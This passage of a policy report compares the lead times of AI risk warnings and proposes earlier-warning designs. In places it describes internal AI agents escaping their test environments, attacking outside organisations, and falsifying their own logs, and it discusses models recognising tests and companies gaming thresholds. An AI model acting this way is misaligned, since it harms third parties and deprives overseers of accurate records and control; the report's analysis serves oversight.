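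Scenarios can serve both planning and warning. The OECD could leave its scenarios unweighted and still name the observations that would favour one over another. Results on METR's open-ended tasks are an obvious candidate, because the slow scenario depends on AI's reasoning not carrying over to new kinds of work. If models start to design tests that METR's staff want to use, that scenario becomes much less likely, and officials could learn this well before 2030.

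## Comparing the reports: agreements, misses and false alarms

The reports did best on hacking, where they usually described a danger some months before the event, and worst when they said what AI could not yet do.

### How the kinds of report differ

| Kind of report | Indicators | Data | Interval | Delay before publication | Revision practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert reviews | Test scores, task lengths, published experiments | Published research | Yearly, with irregular updates | About two months (safety report) | Describe what has changed in the world, without scoring old statements |
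| Government tests (AISI) | Tasks solved, time horizons, cyber ranges | The institute's own tests | One trends report, then single results | About two weeks for a new model, three months for a new trend estimate | Publishes new estimates beside old ones |
| Threat assessments | Judgements, some with probability words | Intelligence, company and open sources | Yearly (US), about 16 months or more (UK) | Four days from cut-off to Senate hearing (US), unknown (UK) | New text replaces old, mostly without explanation |
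| Incident monitor (OECD) | Number of incidents and hazards, and their share of AI news | News stories | Continuous | About a week after press coverage | Relabels old entries, so past counts can change |
| Regulator's report (Netherlands) | Nine ratings of preparedness, product tests | Research, press, court cases, own tests | About twice a year | 16 weeks for the chatbot test | Latest edition prints the old rating beside the new one, with a reason |
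| Forecasts and scenarios | Predicted scores, dates, probabilities | Expert surveys, past trends | With the host report | At least as long as the host report's | Replaced rather than scored |

Recent evidence did not guarantee a useful report. For example, the US assessment barely mentioned AI in cyberattacks. None of the report series seems to include a record of which of its own warnings came true.

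The rows are also less independent than they look. In their chapter on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues cite the US threat assessment, the EU cyber security agency's yearly review and AISI's test results. The closest example they give of an autonomous attack comes from Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign. If a literature review and a security agency agree about a hazard, both may be relying on the same company's report.

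### Warnings and events

The next table compares the earliest datable warning from each kind of report with the event. "By" means an earlier mention probably exists. The table omits a kind of report where no clear warning from it can be dated.

| Hazard | Event | Kind of report | Warning | Grade | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents attack outsiders without orders | Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | Expert review | February 2026 | Described mechanism | 4½ months |
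| | | Regulator | March 2026 | Described mechanism | 3½ months |
| | | Government tests | March 2026 | Described mechanism | About 3 months |
| AI does most of the work in an intrusion | Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Expert review | By January 2025 | Bare mention | 7½ months |
| | | Threat assessment (US) | March 2025 | Bare mention | 6 months |
| | | Threat assessment (UK) | May 2025 | Described mechanism | 4 months |
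| AI gets much better at exploiting software flaws | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Threat assessment (UK) | January 2024 | Described mechanism | 26 months |
| | | Threat assessment (UK), second edition | May 2025 | Dated probability | 11 months |
| | | Government tests | By December 2025 | Described mechanism | 4 months |
| Chatbots harm vulnerable users | First reported death, March 2023 | Regulator | February 2025 | Described mechanism | −22 months |
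| | | Expert review | By February 2026 | Bare mention | −34 months |
| Sexual deepfakes | First victims, late 2017 | Expert review | May 2024 | Described mechanism | About −6½ years |
| | | Regulator | By March 2026 | Bare mention | About −8 years |
| Fully automated deliberate cyberattack | No public case | Threat assessment (UK) | May 2025 | Dated probability | Still open |
| Deepfakes disrupt elections | Elections of 2024 | Threat assessment (US) | 2024 | Bare mention | Attempts happened, disruption not shown |
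| AI helps novices make biological weapons | No public case | Expert review | By January 2025 | Bare mention | Undecided |
| | | Government tests | By December 2025 | Described mechanism | Undecided |
| | | Forecast (unofficial) | 2025 | Dated probability | Undecided |
| AI finds weaknesses in cryptography | Disclosed December 2026 | None | | | Probable miss |

The lead times for hacking are positive, while those for chatbot harms and sexual deepfakes are negative by years. This comparison is partly unfair to the reports, because almost none of the series existed when the first chatbot death was reported, and only the US assessment existed in 2017, when sexual deepfakes appeared. A better criticism is that expert reviewers, who began publishing in May 2024, do not seem to have discussed deaths linked to chatbots until July 2026.

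None of these warnings reached the top grade, which requires a threshold tied to an action. Among the official series, only the NCSC's included a warning with both a probability and a time period.

The shortage of end dates also explains why the table contains so few false alarms, since a warning with no end date can't be shown to be wrong. The hazards in the table are ones that made news or that officials already worried about. Nobody has an independent list of AI hazards to check the reports against, so the table can't give a reliable miss rate.

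### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

A warning about an election expires once the election is over, even if it sets no deadline. In 2024, US intelligence agencies warned of foreign states using generative AI to interfere in American elections. Many people went further and feared that fake videos and recordings would disrupt the vote.

Bengio and colleagues list AI use in influence operations as confirmed, citing companies that caught operators using their models. But those companies found little sign that many people shared the resulting content.

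The figure of about 1% for AI's share of flagged misleading content comes from Meta's December 2024 review of that year's elections on its own platforms. It leaves out fakes that nobody recognised, and one convincing recording could matter more than a thousand crude posts. Meta also had an interest in showing that it had handled the elections well.

Bengio and colleagues conclude more broadly that there is little systematic evidence of widespread or effective AI manipulation, citing two studies from 2025, *Don't Panic (Yet)* and *When It Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections, We're Still Working in the Dark*. Both titles are compatible with a small effect, but the second is a reminder that researchers have mostly failed to find an effect, which is weaker than showing that there was none.

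There are good reasons to expect cheaper fakes to have only a small effect on voters. Distributing a message often costs more than making it, so cheaper fakes reduce only the smaller expense. Voters also hear competing messages, and they have more to lose from changing their minds in real life than in an experiment.

The American warning therefore counts as a hit for predicting attempts, but that was an easy prediction, since it would have been surprising if no foreign state had tried. Anyone who predicted disruption from it probably raised a false alarm. Platforms' precautions might have kept the fakes rare, but the case would be "undecided" only if someone could name a precaution that plausibly did so.

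None of the series has used this outcome to judge the earlier warnings. The US assessment had largely dropped the subject by 2026. Bengio and colleagues came closer to doing so, noting that research had moved from misleading content broadcast at scale to subtler manipulation, such as chatbots that flatter or emotionally exploit their users. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI instead warned in July 2026 of a "gradual erosion of information integrity" that can weaken public trust and democratic debate. That may be true, but because the erosion is gradual, the warning can't be checked against a single election.

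### Biological weapons

In 2025, three leading developers took precautions against biological misuse without firm evidence that they were needed. OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability" under its safety framework, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that further testing would show a dangerous level of ability. Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model set off an early warning in the company's own tests.

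The warning is not a hit, because there is no public case of a novice making such a weapon with AI's help. The evidence for the capability itself is mixed. Bengio and colleagues describe one trial in which AI without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless stand-ins for the real tasks, while earlier trials had found small effects or none. Those trials had few participants and used models that soon became outdated. Better trials are hard to run because researchers could break national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons.

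It isn't a false alarm either, because the companies gave no period after which the danger would have passed. Even a long quiet period would reveal little. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a team of virologists. If those risks stayed constant, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be:

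- at 0.3% a year: 0.997¹⁰, or about 97%
- at 1.5% a year: 0.985¹⁰, or about 86%

One risk estimate is five times the other, but ten years without an event are likely under both, so that record would barely help anyone choose between them.

The case also counts as undecided because the safeguards may have prevented an attack, although they protect only some of the relevant software. According to one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools was both risky and available to anyone. Another study found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 tools. If no attack comes, much of the reason may be that the materials and equipment are hard to get and the laboratory work is hard to do.

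For now, officials have to judge this warning by the evidence behind it and the burden of the precautions. They can't wait to see whether it comes true, because they are trying to prevent the outcome it predicts.

### Encryption

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave breaking encryption as an example of what AI could not do, because current systems lacked the necessary "precise numerical reasoning". Ten months later, the US government announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep data private and prove who sent it.

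The February sentence is based on two studies. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models such as GPT-4o and o1 could decrypt messages, and found that even models built for step-by-step reasoning did poorly. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, 2025) found that every model tested had serious trouble with medium and hard ciphers. In one case, a model identified the pattern of a simple cipher but still made mistakes in the decrypted text.

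Models of that period really were bad at exact calculation. In *AICrypto* (2025), a set of cryptography tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both gave the wrong remainder for 44² divided by 187. The correct answer is 66, which takes a few seconds to find with a calculator.

The December announcement concerned a different skill, AI's new ability to solve open problems in mathematics. The White House's cyber office and two security agencies linked the discoveries to this ability in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

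| | February 2026 | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | Exact calculation, mostly to decrypt messages | Finding weaknesses in the mathematics |
| Models | Those available by 2025 | Unreleased models |
| Who did the work | Models | Researchers testing models, with the models' share undisclosed |
| Result | Mostly failure on harder ciphers | Weaknesses in some cryptography in use, but no "immediate and widespread threat" |

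The December discoveries therefore do not prove the February sentence false, because that sentence was about older models and a different task, and finding a weakness is not the same as achieving a practical break.

It was still a poor guide to the danger, because it named the wrong obstacle. An AI agent can write a program to do its arithmetic, so errors in mental calculation need not stop it. Finding a new weakness takes mathematical insight, and the same edition listed mathematics among the areas where AI had improved most, with gold-medal results on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which came out in July, is a test closer to the December discoveries. An agent studies the code and documents of a cryptographic scheme, proposes an attack and has to show that it works.

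This looks like a miss by all the series. None of the indicators in the first table measures whether AI can find weaknesses in cryptography, and no recurring report seems to have warned that AI might soon be able to.

A useful warning has to come before the discovery or very soon after it, even though nobody has reported any harm and a warning published today might still come before the first victim. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Replacing the encryption won't protect the data they have already stored. Nobody outside the companies and the government knows exactly when the discoveries were made.

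It is also uncertain how serious the secret findings are. Experts quoted on 3 December in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but the companies had not yet made their own statement. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) collects specialists' guesses about which algorithms are affected, but neither the companies nor the government has confirmed any of these guesses. He also points out that many people confused the secret findings with research Anthropic published on 30 November. That research concerned the mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers, and outside cryptographers did not consider it a threat to systems in use.

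Governments were partly prepared because the United States was already moving to post-quantum methods in response to quantum computers. An executive order in June 2026 set deadlines between 2030 and 2035. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), remains confident in the new methods and wants organisations to adopt them much faster. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had previously planned.

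### When the kinds of report disagree

The safety report and AISI's findings were consistent at first. In December 2025, AISI said that models still struggled with realistic cyber challenges, which fits the "cannot yet" that Bengio and colleagues published in the safety report in February. By April, AISI had a faster growth estimate and the result on Mythos Preview, but the February edition of the safety report was still the latest, and its sentence had not changed.

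AISI also provides part of the safety report's secretariat, so the two groups already had ties. The new estimate came too late for an edition that stopped taking evidence before December, and nobody seems to have been responsible for correcting the old sentence afterwards.

When the two conflict over what models can do, officials should usually believe the newer test. Tests are less reliable for predicting what people will do with a model. In virology, the test accurately measured what the model could do, but the later laboratory trial was better evidence of the danger.

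Threat assessments are the natural source on attackers, but the NCSC's reports contain too little about accidents for an official to rely on them alone. An official who read only the test results might think that criminals were already running attacks without human involvement.

The flattest sentences in these reports tend to be the reassuring ones. Warnings come with "could" and "may", while limits come as plain facts.

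| Reassurance | Published | Overtaken by | Time it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled people "will need to remain in the loop" in advanced attacks | May 2025 | OpenAI's accidental break-ins, though not yet by a deliberate attack | 13 months |
| Models "still struggle" with realistic cyber challenges | December 2025 | Mythos Preview in a cyber range | 4 months |
| AI "cannot yet" carry out cyberattacks autonomously | February 2026 | Australian Medicare portal | 4½ months |
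| AI lacks the reasoning needed to break encryption | February 2026 | Disclosure of weaknesses, in part | 10 months |

This habit is natural for scientists, who can observe that a model failed a test but can only infer what a later model will do. It is still the wrong way round for early warning, because the observed failure goes out of date. Some reassurances have failed, but the safety report's statement about loss of control still holds under its own strict definition.

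### Too slow or too vague?

This record may be because the reports are too slow, or because they name most hazards early enough but too vaguely for anyone to act on. One way to tell is to ask, for each hazard, whether the same words would have helped if published six months sooner.

Parents and ministers could probably have used the Dutch authority's chatbot test well before February 2025. The test did not name the apps, but it described specific failures.

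Earlier publication would have changed little in the case of the agents that attacked outsiders. Bengio and colleagues expected the harm to follow a model's release, so their warning would not have led OpenAI to secure its tests better, even if it had come out in August 2025 instead of February 2026. AISI's own July incident supports this reading, because it happened even though AISI's staff had known of the hazard for months.

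Neither explanation fits cryptography. The companies made the discoveries on unreleased models and told the government privately, so even a faster or bolder literature review would not have found them. This problem may get worse. Soghoian, citing Reuters, writes that the NSA has stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed that any future work require security clearances and let the agency see the findings first.

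Vagueness explains more of the failures on frontier hazards than slowness does, and the reverse is true for consumer harms. But slowness also contributes to vagueness about frontier hazards. Each report has to last a year, during which the capabilities it describes double two or three times. Writers have good reason to write "could", because a more definite statement may be wrong within months.

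## Monitoring designs that would give earlier warning

Warnings about frontier models were late mostly because new findings were held for the next edition of a report, and because the companies that had the decisive facts either kept them private or had not noticed them. Governments have begun to address the second cause through new laws and agreements with developers. These measures gave the public no advance notice of the break-ins of summer 2026, but a prompt review of the companies' own test records might have.

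### Updates triggered by events

A yearly report that comes out two months after its evidence cut-off leaves out a newly demonstrated hazard for 8 months on average and 14 at worst. Its writers could also publish a short update within a month of a defined event, such as a model passing a test that the current edition describes as too hard. For a hazard that sets off this trigger, the delay falls to one month. Other hazards still wait for the next edition, so if the trigger catches a share *p* of new hazards, the average delay in months is:

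*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 8 = 8 − 7*p*

The table compares this with more frequent editions, all with the same two-month production delay. The last two columns show how often a report would cover a hazard too late if the first harm came eight or four months after the first demonstration.

| Schedule | Average delay | Longest delay | Late, 8-month gap | Late, 4-month gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
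| Yearly | 8 months | 14 months | 50% | 83% |
| Half-yearly | 5 months | 8 months | 0% | 67% |
| Quarterly | 3.5 months | 5 months | 0% | 33% |
| Yearly, with a trigger that catches half | 4.5 months | 14 months | 25% | 42% |
| Yearly, with a trigger that catches 90% | 1.7 months | 14 months | 5% | 8% |

A trigger gives earlier warning on average than half-yearly editions if it catches more than three in seven new hazards. But someone has to define the trigger in advance, so the hazards it misses are likely to be unfamiliar ones, and frequent editions protect better against those.

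Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, already publishes a quarterly risk monitor based on tests of Chinese and Western models. A group that runs its own tests can realistically keep that pace because repeating a test takes much less work than getting a hundred experts to agree on a text.

Expert reviewers could manage triggered updates more easily than quarterly editions. Bengio's note about OpenAI's o3 model, added to the 2025 safety report within 55 days, was an informal triggered update. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans briefs on pressing issues as they arise. Its open-ended list of examples includes the environment, child safety, governance instruments and sectors such as space and financial markets, but not hacking by frontier models or loss of control.

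The main drawback of triggered updates is false alarms. Benaich (2026) notes in *The State of AI Report 2026*, a yearly industry review, that models are nearing the maximum scores within months on benchmarks meant to challenge them for years. A trigger based on record scores would fire so often that ministers would stop reading the updates. It would be better to publish an update whenever new evidence contradicts a sentence in the current edition. Under that rule, the AI Security Institute's April result on Claude Mythos Preview would have required at least qualifying the phrase "cannot yet execute them autonomously", and one paragraph would have been enough.

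### Access before release and during internal use

Government testers can learn of a capability before customers do if the developer gives them early access. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give them this access for up to 30 days before a model's release. The White House had finished the framework by early August. Officials explained it to the major AI companies at a closed-door meeting, according to the Center for AI Safety, and did not plan to publish the details. They were still refusing to release them in November, The Information reported that month in "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework".

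Officials could get warning about six weeks earlier, because governments have usually published their test results two weeks or more after a model's release. The public won't benefit if the findings are kept secret, as the rules are.

Officials have good reason to keep the exact tests secret, because a developer that knew them could train its models to pass. But that doesn't justify hiding which models qualify, what officials look for and what they do if they find it. The demand for openness comes from both sides of American politics. Senate Democrats have called for a detailed public framework, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the existing one.

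The framework may also not be fully voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Compulsion could give officials more access, but companies that fear a blocked release have a reason to show them as little as possible.

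More seriously, a review before release comes too late for hazards that arise inside the company. Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect developers to be the first users of their own best models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get (*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Only one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already been released, and according to Lawfare, OpenAI had initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials were therefore already worried about what that family of models could do, but the danger in July came from how OpenAI was running its tests. The framework covers only models' cybersecurity capabilities, so a review under it might have missed that danger too.

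California and New York have started to ask about internal use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, according to the office's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. That would cut the average wait to about six weeks, but a developer can set another "reasonable schedule" just by telling the office in writing. Under New York's version, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the state must agree to any different schedule.

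Both laws cover summaries of "any assessment", so a company that makes no assessment may have nothing to send. Arnold and Llerena warn that such rules reward companies for skipping assessments or doing them less rigorously, unless the law also sets minimum requirements. They favour regular reports that aren't tied to a release, because a release date encourages companies to rush. They credit this idea to evaluators such as METR.

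### Incident reports with legal deadlines

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American law to require frontier developers to report serious safety incidents. Similar requirements in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines.

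| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Redacted reports of yearly independent audits |
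| EU AI Act and code of practice | European AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Reports are confidential |

The state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Illinois details come from Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, and the European deadlines from ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) and BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The EU has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. The European Commission's draft guidance on that duty (2025) does not cover the rules for general-purpose models.

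The deadlines are short, but the American laws cover very few events. All three define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
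- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three require actual harm, so the reports they trigger can't give warning before the first harm occurs. California's legislature wanted earlier warning. Its findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), describe reporting as a way for the government to monitor and respond to dangerous capabilities as they emerge.

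Only the fourth kind could have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena break it into three conditions. The first is that the agents deceived OpenAI, which they may have done, though they may also have just used every means available. The second excludes tests designed to bring out deception, but the attack happened during a test of hacking skill, so the exclusion doesn't apply. The third, increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

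California's officials reached the same conclusion. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

Supporters of SB 53 see its narrowness as a strength. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law leaves room for experiment by basing its rules on demonstrated rather than hypothetical risks. The state's emergency office says the law was never meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Too many trivial reports would indeed make the serious ones harder to notice.

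That argument would be stronger if reports were burdensome, but the law, as published by Counsel Stack, requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring reports of events that would change officials' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced skill in biology or hacking, and security failures. A company could send a brief notice first and the details later, so that its staff can concentrate on stopping the incident. This seems the better design, because a false alarm would take only a few hours of an official's time, and the present law didn't require a report of an attack on an outside company.

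In August OpenAI, too, asked California to broaden SB 53, so that it covers models in training or evaluation and conduct that could get past an outsider's security and expose confidential data. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* includes the cynical reading that the company is advertising how powerful its unreleased models are. Even so, the amendment would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. It would probably not cover the agents' earlier activity inside OpenAI, which was the better warning but affected no outsider.

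In November, California still needed to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out the law. The same few experts are writing the risk reports, the reporting rules and the advice on both. Ziosi's dozen or so co-authors include Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 safety report, and one person who has since joined the state's emergency office. Ziosi and Bengio also helped lead the groups that wrote the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025).

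The public would still learn about incidents late under a broader definition. California and New York exempt individual reports from public records requests, and each yearly summary covers the incidents reviewed since the last one. An incident that California reviews in February 2027 might not reach the public until January 2028, and then without the company's name.

### Air accidents as a comparison

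Published investigations can achieve a great deal in aviation, but agreed rules often fail to produce them. After the Hugging Face attack, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft maker restricted a crash investigation the way OpenAI had restricted the outside inquiry into its agents.

METR and Redwood Research's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the researchers agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the researchers had no access to the internal model largely responsible, and that OpenAI had not kept about 10% of the agents' logs. Fortune concludes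 that a regulator should have the power to compel cooperation.

The international aviation rules known as Annex 13 already give accident investigators a common procedure. A preliminary report usually appears after about 30 days, and the final report is generally due within a year. Yet countries publish final reports on only about half of the accidents investigated under these rules, according to Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026). China has still not published one on the 2022 China Eastern crash. The usual explanation is a shortage of qualified investigators, and some cases are politically sensitive because officials suspect that someone crashed the plane deliberately.

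AI incidents are easier to hide than airline crashes, because a developer may be the only one who knows what its agents did. Expecting states to publish more than half of their AI investigations would be optimistic. The outside inquiry into OpenAI produced a report about six weeks after the attack, faster than most crash investigations, partly because it left out the awkward questions.

New York's law deals with the staffing problem. Developers will pay fees to fund the new oversight office, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The office can also write rules that require more information after an incident. Neither the funding nor the rulemaking power requires the office to publish a full investigation.

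### Thresholds and alerts

No recurring report has yet tied a threshold to an action. Doing so would save the time officials otherwise spend debating whether a result is serious enough. For example, the AI Security Institute could have announced in December 2025 that British officials would alert hospitals and utilities within a week of any model completing a full attack in one of the institute's cyber ranges. Mythos Preview would have crossed that threshold by 20 April 2026, eight weeks before the Medicare breach.

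Thresholds should be based on enough test runs to limit errors due to chance. If the threshold is five successes in ten runs, a model with a true success rate of 30% will reach it by chance about 15% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 60% will miss it about 17% of the time. With a threshold of 20 successes in 40 runs, those error rates fall to under 1% and about 7%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, the extra 30 runs would cost about $5,000, which is small compared with the cost of a false national alert.

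Gaming of thresholds is harder to prevent. A company that would face new restrictions if its model crossed a threshold has a reason to keep the model's test results just below it, for example by giving testers a version with poor tools. Evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested, could have the same effect without anyone at the company intending it. Testers can keep their tasks secret, build their own tools and retest models after release, but these measures require access that many testers lack.

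Fixed thresholds also miss hazards that nobody thought to measure, such as AI finding weaknesses in cryptography. Experts who can raise the alarm on judgement alone can fill some of this gap, and the EU has given this power to a scientific panel of independent experts. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) reports that the European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026. Its 60 members serve two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026).

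The Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level (the legal text is in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*). Suspicion is a much lower bar than the harm that American state laws mostly require. After an alert, the Commission may use its investigative powers, but it doesn't have to.

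This is probably the best-designed existing alert power for frontier models, because experts can use it before anyone has been hurt and without first agreeing on a numerical threshold. Its main weakness is that panel members can suspect only what they have heard about, and in June 2026 very few people outside OpenAI could have known that its agents were cooperating. The article also doesn't require anyone to publish an alert, so other governments might never learn of one.

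### Developers' records and their employees

Developers' records of what customers ask their models to do, and of what the models do in internal tests, could reveal a hazard early. Anthropic used customer records to detect the espionage campaign of 2025. If every large developer had to send a regulator monthly figures on the accounts it had banned and how those accounts had used AI, officials could see a new kind of attack spreading without waiting for a company to choose a case to publish.

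Counts of accounts banned for misuse would be easy to misread. A company that looks harder for misuse will ban more accounts and appear more dangerous, so it should also report how many accounts it checked. Aggregated counts would protect customers' privacy better than individual records, but would omit the details that make an unusual case stand out.

The second kind of record might have helped more in 2026. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the break-ins by Anthropic's models affected three organisations and began as early as April. Anthropic found them by manually auditing more than 140,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again*.

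Spot checks would not have been enough. Suppose three of the 140,000 runs were break-ins, one for each organisation. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 3% chance of finding at least one break-in, and would have had to read 63% of the runs to raise that chance to 95%. Developers therefore need software that screens every run and passes suspicious ones to human reviewers. They also need complete logs. OpenAI's were incomplete, and the agents had falsified some of their own records.

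Employees can warn the government about risks their company has noticed but doesn't want to report. SB 53 bans retaliation against staff who report catastrophic risks and requires anonymous reporting channels, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois will add similar protections in January, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

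Whistleblower protections may not cover the people most likely to see a problem first. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who is eligible for them. If the law covers only those whose job is to manage serious risks, it might not protect an engineer who repaired the outage that OpenAI's agents caused on 4 July.

Whistleblowers would also raise some false alarms, since an employee may see a strange log but not the explanation for it. California's law keeps their reports out of public records, which limits the damage from mistaken claims but also keeps correct ones from the public. Willingness to speak doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July calling for ways to pace AI development.

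### Forecasts that the next edition must score

A report would also be more useful if its writers published the probability that a given capability will appear by a given date, and had to score these forecasts in the next edition. This would let them warn of a capability before anyone demonstrates it, though it wouldn't bring in new evidence any sooner. The scores would show readers how far to trust the writers' forecasts.

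Benaich's yearly review comes closest to this practice. Benaich, an investor, makes predictions in each edition and later grades them, which none of the official series does. The 2026 edition is the ninth. He correctly predicted that Nvidia would fail to buy the chip designer Arm, and that an open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1, as DeepSeek-R1 then did. But his announcement mentions only successes, so readers can't work out his hit rate, and without probabilities they can't tell how confident he was in each prediction.

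One edition could be enough to expose a serious bias in a report's forecasts. Suppose a report includes 20 forecasts that its writers call 30% likely, all due before the next edition. About six should come true. If 12 do, the writers have almost certainly underestimated the pace of change, because well-calibrated forecasters would see 12 or more only about once in 200 times. With only ten forecasts, they would see six or more come true about once in 21 times. Several AI forecasts may depend on the same new model, so a real report would need more forecasts.

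Writers who know that someone will score them may choose easy questions, such as whether models will improve at mathematics. An outside group could choose the questions instead, including a few about each hazard the writers dismiss. A 40-member UN panel might find it hard to agree on a number, but it could publish the median estimate and the range, which would show disagreement better than compromise wording does.

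The drawbacks of publishing probability forecasts are mostly political. A minister may treat a 20% forecast as a promise that nothing will happen, and opponents will quote the misses. Publishing them still seems worthwhile, because readers of the current reports discover the misses anyway, but later and without an explanation.

### The 2026 break-ins under each design

The break-ins are a useful test because their dates are fairly well known. The table assumes that each design had been in place and used competently. It measures lead time from 18 June, when an OpenAI model entered the Australian Medicare portal.

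| Design | First usable evidence | Earliest warning | Recipient | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dated forecast in the safety report | Trend in task lengths | 3 February | Public | 19 weeks |
| Threshold on a cyber range | Mythos Preview results, by 20 April | Late April | Government, then public | About 7 weeks |
| Update within a month | Mythos Preview results, by 20 April | 20 May | Public | 4 weeks |
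| Monthly screening of test records | Anthropic's break-ins, from April | End of May | Government or public | 2½ weeks |
| EU panel alert | Mythos Preview results | After 1 June | EU officials | 2½ weeks at most |
| Whistleblower | OpenAI's irregular activity, May | May or June | Government | A few weeks, or none |
| Broader incident law, 72 hours | Outage at OpenAI, 4 July | 7 July | Government | −3 weeks |
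| Broader incident law, 15 days | Outage at OpenAI, 4 July | 19 July | Government | −4½ weeks |
| SB 53 as written | None that qualified | No warning | | |
| US review before release | None, for the unreleased model | No warning | | |

The earliest warnings would also have been the least specific. Officials would have learned from a February forecast or an April alert that AI might soon run whole attacks, but not that they should worry about a company's own tests. Anthropic's records would have shown that danger, because its models had already left their test environments and attacked outsiders. If Anthropic had published this at the end of May, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to check its own tests about two and a half weeks before the Medicare breach and more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

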